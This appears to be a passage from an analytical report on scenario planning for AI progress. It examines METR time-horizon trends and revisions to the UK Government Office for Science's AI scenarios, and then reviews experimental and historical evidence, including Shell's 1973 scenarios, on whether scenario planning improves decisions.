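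Part of the gap comes from the change of tasks in January 2026, which raised METR's estimate for GPT-5 to 214 minutes. If the curves start there, they give 6.4 hours for February. Cotra reports a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, so the February result was compatible with all four scenarios after all. The same correction raises the accelerating curve to about 17 hours in November. The reported 40 hours is 2.3 times that. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in the human task times could shift the horizons by the same factor.

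Such errors should affect growth rates less, because a mistake that multiplies every horizon by the same amount leaves the doubling time unchanged. METR (2026) had not retested the oldest models on its new task set, so it could not compare the old and new sets directly over the whole period since 2019. When it combined old results for those models with new results for later ones, the doubling time was 196 days, the same as with the old set alone. Growth rates still depend on the period measured, and the recent trend is much faster. The Government Office for Science quotes a doubling time of about seven months, but it also reports that the horizon grew from 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, which is seven and a half doublings in 23 months, or one every three months.

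### Fast progress and accelerating progress

A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months is growing exponentially, whereas in the explosion case the doubling time itself keeps shrinking. There is some evidence that it has been shrinking. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025, and 3.6 months is about 110 days. An early explosion would look like this, but so would a single large change, such as developers spending far more on reinforcement learning. The effect of that change would fade once the spending stopped rising so quickly.

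The last figure in the sequence also comes from a different test. The tasks behind METR's original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). The new set has much longer tasks, but Faisal notes that most of its human completion times are estimates. An error that grew with task length would distort the trend as well as the level. For example, ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, though this can't be settled from the published data. Nguyen and Fithian recommend reading time horizons together with diagnostic plots for checking what they measure, especially as tests add longer tasks. Kinniment and colleagues include an appendix of time-horizon diagnostics in the November update.

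Most of the tasks still concern software and AI research. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. It has also found that AI does substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic checks score it. Faisal reports that Naam estimated horizons for real work, at 80% reliability, of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI.

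AI's weak judgement matters most for the explosion case. Developers can't easily train AI to choose good research directions, because it takes months or years to find out whether a direction was good. According to Newsroom America, Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that the models' weakness on open-ended tasks did not surprise him. METR tested few tasks that depend on judgement, so its results are weak evidence about how long the weakness will last.

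*The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* says METR's chart is a key reference for the *International AI Safety Report* and that experts also use it to forecast AI capabilities and their economic effects. The chart suits this work because it covers models released since 2019. But people have also used it to draw conclusions it cannot support. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reports that some chief executives have radically changed strategy because AI might eventually replace whole departments, although the chart does not measure how many jobs AI can displace.

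### A plateau that keeps moving

Each set of scenarios bases its lowest case on the AI systems of the year it was written. Mollick's plateau kept AI near its 2024 level, when the horizon was about four minutes. The OECD's Progress Stalls scenario allows one more doubling after GPT-5, which gives a horizon of 4.6 hours. A plateau that began in November 2026 would start with a horizon of about a working week, roughly 600 times the 2024 figure, though that ratio is very rough because the tests changed.

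Rapid progress has therefore ruled out a plateau at particular levels, but AI could still stop improving at a higher level. A team can avoid wrongly dropping the plateau case when AI passes the 2024 level by giving the case a date, such as "AI stops improving in early 2027, at the level of the best models released by then." That remains possible whatever happened in 2025, and the team can update the date and level each year.

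In the Government Office for Science's slow trajectory, AI in 2030 completes software and other checkable tasks that would take an experienced person days. METR reported a result that matched that length about five months after the office published its scenarios, although the reliability was uncertain. In the middle trajectory, the tasks would take a person a month or longer. If the length of task AI can complete doubled every 3.6 months, it would grow from 40 hours to a 167-hour working month by about July 2027. The office says its scenarios are not extrapolations from any single benchmark. Planners should therefore give less weight to task length when telling the trajectories apart, and more to whether AI learns on the job or produces original ideas.

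### What the British government changed

The Government Office for Science wrote its first set quickly for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023 and warned that parts might soon become dated. It published the set in April 2025 and replaced it in June 2026. The table shows how the two sets correspond:

| 2023 scenario | 2026 scenario | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | Adoption falls from 2 to 1; developers find more ways to build products from existing models |
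| AI "Wild West" | Open Frontier | Capability falls from 3 to 1; open models bring more benefits |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | Adoption rises from 3 to 5, because job losses on this scale require most firms to use AI |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Take-Off | Security falls from 4 to 1 and cooperation from 2 to 1 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | None | The office merged its themes into Take-Off |
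| None | Augmented Growth | New scenario, with safer AI and many new jobs |

The scores in the two sets are not directly comparable, because the office resets the bottom of each scale to the lowest level it still considers plausible. Slow Burn has a lower adoption score than AI Disappoints, even though people use AI widely in it. In AI Disappoints, capabilities had improved "somewhat" since the early 2020s and investors were looking for the next big development. By 2026 the office thought AI was unlikely to disappoint conclusively, even if the highest capabilities took longer to arrive.

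The office deliberately left largely favourable futures out of its first set of scenarios. It partly reversed that decision by adding Augmented Growth to balance risks and opportunities.

The revised 2026 set also lacks a useful case, in which the most capable AI is also fairly safe. In the earlier set, Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge combined the highest capability score with a safety score of 4. The office lowered the safety score to match the scenario's themes and to absorb Unpredictable Advanced AI, which had a score of 1. A department that wants to test a policy against that case can adapt the older scenario, but will have to update its account of the technology. A team that merges two scenarios should check which combinations of scores are lost.

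### How often to revise

The office kept its critical uncertainties broadly the same but rewrote all the evidence behind them. This suggests revising different parts of a scenario set at different intervals. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a recorded figure is too low by a factor of about 1.8 after three months and about ten after a year, so a team should update its starting figures every quarter. The stories can last about a year if they describe what AI can do in 2030 instead of tracking particular models, and the choice of uncertainties can last longer. A team should also revise early if a reliable measurement falls outside every scenario, because the set then no longer covers the present.

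Revising the scenarios creates work for the people who use them as well as for those who revise them. The British health department adapted three of the 2026 scenarios by interviewing clinicians, regulators and AI specialists, coding the transcripts and redrafting the results. If the central set changed every quarter, the department would have to repeat much of that work or use an outdated version. Two departments might also test related policies against different editions and so lose the shared baseline that the central set is meant to provide. Publishing a short list of changes, as the office did in an annex, at least lets users see which parts of their work to redo.

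Changing a plan usually costs more than changing a scenario. The claims company preferred rebuilding the whole business (plan C) to automating in stages (plan B) once the two faster cases were more than 58% likely. Suppose that switching between the plans costs £2 million in either direction. With p as the probability of the faster cases, and the original payoffs still holding, moving from B to C pays only when:

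29.5p − 17 > 2

That means p has to exceed 64%. Moving back is worthwhile only when 17 − 29.5p is greater than 2, that is, when p is below 51%. Between 51% and 64%, the company should keep its current plan. It can therefore revise its probabilities every quarter without changing plans each time.

A sign that doesn't appear on time needs similarly careful interpretation. Greenblatt had seen reasons to expect very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour time horizon by August. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours, and he concluded that progress had been only somewhat faster than before. Six months later, METR's estimate was 12 hours. Greenblatt was right to revise his view when the sign didn't appear on time, but an organisation that had dropped its faster cases altogether in August 2025 would have needed them again by February 2026.

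### Explaining signs away

People who favour one case can usually find a reason why the latest evidence doesn't count against it. Someone who expects a plateau can say that a new model did well only because developers trained it for the test. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion can say that six months passed with little news because developers were keeping their advances secret. Either explanation may be right on a given occasion, so the habit is hard to notice.

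A written forecast makes errors harder to overlook. In January 2026, Cotra gave a median of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. After the February result, she wrote that her forecast already seemed much too conservative, even though she could easily have used its wide confidence interval as an excuse not to revise it. The time horizon reported in November, a working week, is right at her 80th percentile. It was therefore not far outside her stated range, but anyone could see that she had guessed too low. Benjamin Todd's scoring of AI forecasts suggests that most people have erred in the same direction.

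A team can go further and write down how likely a sign would be in each case before it looks. Suppose the claims company gives the two faster cases a 40% chance. It expects a certain test result with a probability of 60% in those cases and 20% in the slower ones. If the result appears, the updated probability of the faster cases is:

(0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 67%

That is enough to justify moving to plan C. Suppose a director who dislikes plan C sees the result, argues that this result was quite likely in the slower cases too, and raises the 20% to 45%. The answer falls to 47%, and the company stays with plan B. The director might have a good argument, but should have to explain why nobody made it before the result came in.

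The reasons for doubting that METR's November result shows an explosion could be misused in the same way, because long tasks will always be scarce and critics can always name a kind of work the test leaves out. A team that relies on those reasons now should say what would change its mind, such as a rise of more than fifteenfold on the same tasks by November 2027, with measured human times for the longest ones. A team that believes an explosion has begun could agree to lower its estimate if the rise is less than sevenfold.

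## Whether scenario planning improves decisions

The claims company could build its scenarios, test its plans and watch its signposts, and still not know whether any of this had helped. It might have chosen to automate in stages anyway, or done just as well with a good forecast instead. People who say that scenario planning works may mean that scenarios change what managers believe, that they change what managers choose, that the new choices turn out better, or that scenarios beat a good probabilistic forecast. There is less evidence for each of these than for the one before it.

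Experiments on scenario planning are rare. *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2023) reports that there are 23 distinct ways of building scenarios and that researchers have tested few of them. The main experiments concern subjects such as freight, house prices and market share, so they are only indirect evidence about AI scenarios.

### Changing beliefs

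Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple Scenario Development*, tested whether scenarios make people less sure of their forecasts. MBA students forecast quantities such as a firm's profit margin or market share before and after a scenario exercise. Each time, they gave a best estimate and a range meant to have a 90% chance of containing the true value. The ranges were wider after the exercise, but there was no control group, so the students might have widened them because they had thought about the question for longer.

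Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) asked psychology undergraduates to forecast quantities such as Chicago's murder rate and the world's population over five decades. Those who had read scenarios were more confident than a control group that had not.

Wider ranges help only people who were overconfident. Someone whose 90% ranges contain the true value only half the time should widen them, but if the ranges already contain it nine times in ten, widening them makes the forecasts less useful.

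Schoemaker thought the effect came from the conjunction fallacy, the error of judging a detailed story likelier than a simple one, which Tversky and Kahneman had found in forecasters. He expected a vivid account of an extreme outcome to make it seem more probable and so widen the range. Later randomised trials found no evidence of this, according to the British Academy of Management's *The effect of scenario planning on individuals' perceptions of uncertain futures*. The researchers suspect that any benefit comes from making a group discuss uncomfortable subjects in an organised way, but their trials did not test this.

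The wording of the questions also affects how wide a range of outcomes people consider. Guides to scenario planning usually tell people to imagine extreme but "plausible" outcomes. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, randomly assigned 264 graduates to give "probable", "plausible" or "surprising" high and low values for British house prices a year after a baseline of £264,244, and for monthly Covid deaths in England. For house prices, the average gap between the high and low values was roughly £76,000 for "probable", £91,000 for "plausible" and £193,000 for "surprising".

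The difference between "surprising" and "plausible" was 0.66 standard deviations for house prices, a fairly large effect, but only 0.29 for Covid deaths, where a few enormous answers seem to have pulled up the average. "Plausible" stretched people's estimates little more than "probable" did. Everyone in the trial saw diagrams of the forces at work, so the trial can compare the three wordings but cannot measure the effect of scenario planning as a whole. Participants also worked alone online for about 20 minutes, so the trial did not test group discussion. Still, asking for "surprising" instead of "plausible" values takes no extra work. The Government Office for Science set the ends of its scales at the limits of what it considered plausible for 2030, and might have set them further apart if it had asked its experts for surprising values.

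### Changing choices

People often choose differently when the same facts are described differently. A manager may approve a plan that "keeps 80 of 100 jobs" but reject one that "cuts 20". *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) reports an experiment with 252 graduate management students in which scenario planning reduced this framing bias. It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did, but the students rated that quality themselves and may have rated it highly because they enjoyed the exercise.

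The best evidence on experienced people comes from Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*. They ran three one-day workshops for American transport agencies, which wanted advice on real investments such as highways, railways and ports over the next 30 years. The experts included company owners, government planners and academics. The first two workshops followed this sequence:

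1. Each expert said in an online survey whether the agency should make each investment, and how certain they were.
2. The researchers assigned each expert to one scenario at random, while balancing the types of organisation in each group.
3. The groups discussed their scenarios. Each member then divided 100 points among the investments and vetoed between one and three as wasteful, using poker chips.
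4. The experts answered the survey again.
5. All the groups met, watched videos of every scenario and compared their verdicts, and the experts answered the survey a third time.

In the second workshop, the experts changed 198 of 285 judgements (69%) between the first survey and the last. Their average confidence barely changed, from 81.1% to 81.4%. In the first workshop they changed 55% of 343 judgements, again with no significant overall change in confidence. These figures include small shifts in certainty, and there was no control group, so it is unknown how many answers would have changed anyway.

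The direction of the changes is more informative. Of all the judgements that experts changed after working with a single scenario, 47% became more favourable to the investment and 53% less favourable. For investments that their group found useful, 63% of the changed judgements became more favourable, and for those it found wasteful, 69% became less favourable. Some of the agreement between experts and their group was inevitable, because the same experts had cast the group's votes.

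Experts in the survey were asked what the agency should do whichever future arrived, yet their advice shifted towards what suited the scenario they had been randomly assigned. An organisation that shows each team only one scenario could therefore bias that team's advice. This is a good reason to keep the last half-hour of GO-Science's stress test, when the groups compare their results.

The third workshop, at a federal agency, tested whether scenarios make flexible investments more attractive. For each of 13 types of infrastructure, 27 experts chose among four strategies, which ranged from building specific projects to setting money aside for that type of infrastructure. That gave 351 recommendations before the workshop and 351 after it:

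| Strategy | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (least flexible) | 229 (65%) | 176 (50%) |
| 2 | 53 (15%) | 54 (15%) |
| 3 | 43 (12%) | 81 (23%) |
| 4 (most flexible) | 26 (7%) | 40 (11%) |

The shift is large enough to matter to an agency's budget, although half the recommendations were still for the least flexible strategy. It is probably less certain than the statistics suggest, because each expert made 13 recommendations, which are likely to have moved together. The 351 pairs therefore carry less information than answers from 351 people would. The experts also read in the survey how flexible each strategy was, which may have hinted at the expected answer.

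Scenarios can therefore change experts' choices, but a more flexible choice is not always better. The claims company pays £4 million for its flexibility if AI reaches a plateau, and a transport agency that keeps its options open may have to wait longer for a bridge it needs now.

### Improving results

*Overcoming strategic persistence* (Healey and Hodgkinson, 2024) came closer to measuring results. Participants played several rounds of a business simulation in which they had to abandon their old strategy to succeed. Players who first imagined different futures for the industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy, and so more likely to switch to the winning one.

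The simulation rewarded switching, so the experiment cannot be used to distinguish good judgement from a general willingness to change. If the old strategy had remained the best, the same exercise might have made players worse off. A fair test would include some games that reward switching and others that reward keeping the old strategy, and check whether scenarios help people to tell them apart.

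The exercise also helped players less if they had been very successful with the old strategy. Phadnis and colleagues found a similar pattern in their second workshop. After working with one scenario, experts changed 71% of all their judgements but only 37% of those they had been certain about. Scenario exercises may therefore be least likely to change the minds of the managers who most need to reconsider.

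Outside the laboratory, Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis (2001) found that companies using scenario planning grew faster and were more profitable. But Phadnis and colleagues point out that strong companies may be more likely to take up scenario planning, since they can spare the staff and money for it.

A convincing field trial would need a very large number of decisions. Suppose scenarios raise the chance that a major investment turns out well from 50% to 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need this many decisions in each group:

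n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 385

Researchers would need 385 decisions made with scenarios and another 385 made without them. A company that makes two such decisions a year would take more than 190 years to supply the first 385. Researchers could pool decisions from many companies, but companies practise the method differently and rarely publish their strategies. Even then, an investment may do well because of a lucky rise in prices.

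Supporters of scenario planning often cite success stories in place of stronger evidence. *Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention* calls these stories extremely weak as scientific evidence, because they don't show how the method works or what its limits are, and recommends studying failures as well. Consultants have little reason to publish exercises that produced nothing useful. Frith and Tapinos (2020) note that the literature rarely shows how any recommended step leads to a particular outcome.

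Some scholars argue that experiments are poorly suited to studying scenario planning, because its effect depends on the particular group and organisation. Derbyshire and colleagues respond with a comparison to medicine, where doctors test a drug and a social treatment separately even if they expect the two to work best together. The comparison is persuasive, because researchers can test whether a story, a discussion or a choice of words has an effect without claiming to have reproduced a whole company.

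### Shell and the oil shock of 1973

The best-known success story comes from Shell, whose book on 40 years of scenarios still presents the 1973 oil shock as a "scenario success" (Shell, 2013). Much of the story comes from Wack, but even he found that most of the company did not act on the 1972 scenarios at first.

Shell's planners expected a disruption but badly underestimated the price of oil. The highest of their January 1973 scenarios, "Energy Crisis", had oil rising to $6.15 a barrel, according to *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (Jefferson, 2022). Jefferson, who became Shell's chief economist a year after these scenarios, recalls telling Shell's chairman to expect $10 to $12, which he says was in line with what happened. If he remembers correctly, his guess was closer than any of the scenarios. But he published the comparison about fifty years later,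 and people remember their good guesses better than their bad ones.

It is also hard to establish what Shell did differently because of its scenarios. The historian Bretton Fosbrook doubts that they had much effect on operations, and argues in *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (2017) that scenarios gained their legitimacy from the rise of "thought leaders" in business. Turnbull (2022), in *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’*, replies that Wack's papers show that the scenarios did influence the company, for example in its leaders' decision to warn the governments of oil-consuming countries. However, other oil companies issued similar warnings, so Shell might have done the same without scenarios.

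Jefferson describes one expensive effect of scenario planning at Shell. The thinking behind an early scenario, in which coal and nuclear power supplied a much larger share of the world's energy, led Shell to buy half of the nuclear company Gulf General Atomics in 1973. Shell later concluded that nobody could build the company's reactor profitably, and its partner bought it out in 1981. Jefferson also says that scenario work helped him persuade Shell's chemicals planners in 1975, when they were considering a major expansion, that an apparent recovery was only customers restocking. He still considers scenarios a huge advantage.

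*Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history based on Shell's scenario archive, argues that management writers turned the company's scenario planning into a myth and that historians on Shell's payroll helped make it a brand. It also argues that Shell used scenarios to persuade governments and the public that oil multinationals had a lasting role. Scenarios could have worked well for that purpose even if they did not improve the company's investments.

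The record indicates that scenarios alerted some of Shell's managers to a disruption and influenced some decisions, both good and bad. Nobody has shown that Shell came through the crisis better because of them, since showing this would require comparing Shell with similar companies that had the same information but no scenarios.

### Scenarios against a good forecast

None of these experiments compares scenarios with a good probabilistic forecast. Meissner and Wulf compared them with traditional planning tools, which is an easier test. In Tetlock's experiments, scenarios led people to give probabilities that added up to more than one. That is evidence against using scenarios to produce forecasts, but little evidence on whether to use them to choose a plan.

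Organisations use scenarios and forecasts for the same decisions, so researchers could compare the results, though advocates of scenarios argue that this is unfair because scenarios are meant for deep uncertainty. Researchers might give one group of managers probabilities for AI's time horizon a year ahead, a second group four scenarios and a third group both, then ask everyone to divide a budget between today's tools and more advanced ones. A year later, they could calculate what each budget would have earned. They would have to repeat this with many questions, because a group could do best on any single question by luck.

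RAND's games and the expert surveys of AI progress cannot substitute for such a trial, since neither compares people who used scenarios with people who decided without them. Phadnis and colleagues suggest combining scenarios with formal decision analysis, so the third group may be the most interesting. For now, an organisation with good forecasts has no experimental evidence for replacing them with scenarios.

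### Criticisms and replies

Critics say that scenarios give managers an excuse not to decide, because there is always another future to consider. *Scenario planning interventions in organizations* compares a successful exercise with a failed one and describes how managers facing a dilemma may put off the decision, pass it to someone else or defend a failing strategy. It suggests interviewing participants beforehand to find out whether the organisation is ready to act. Defenders can reply that waiting is sometimes right, as it is for the claims company's later stages. Waiting differs from indecision when managers have paid for an option and set a date for using it. A team that leaves a workshop having done neither has probably postponed the decision.

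A scenario set also reflects the people who made it. In E&E News' *An oil giant predicted future warming — but missed the virus*, a professor named Zalik objects that Shell's scenarios omit public ownership of the oil and gas industry, an option that an oil company's staff are unlikely to suggest. McKinsey's *Overcoming obstacles to effective scenario planning* adds that scenario exercises can suffer from the biases they should correct, such as overconfidence and the neglect of unlikely events. Inviting outsiders helps, and Phadnis and colleagues' workshops included community groups as well as freight companies. But the host agencies still chose which investments to discuss, so even a more varied group may consider only a few options.

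The most damaging criticism is that scenarios often leave out the future that happens. Critics quoted by E&E News say that Shell missed the fall in oil demand during the pandemic, and the OECD's four curves for AI all ran below METR's later results. Harvard Business Review (2013) gives the usual defence, that scenario planning at Shell was never really about predicting the future. That is reasonable for a scenario that didn't come true, since working through one disruption may prepare a company for another. But people who use this defence cannot also count the arrival of the 1973 crisis as proof that the method works.

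Proponents also reply that many organisations use scenarios badly. Schoemaker and Phadnis argue that companies get the full benefit only if they link scenarios to their other processes. This is plausible, and researchers have tested only workshops that lasted a day at most. But the argument also makes the method harder to test, because supporters can blame any failure on poor links. They could avoid this by writing down beforehand which links an organisation needs and which decisions should change if the exercise works.
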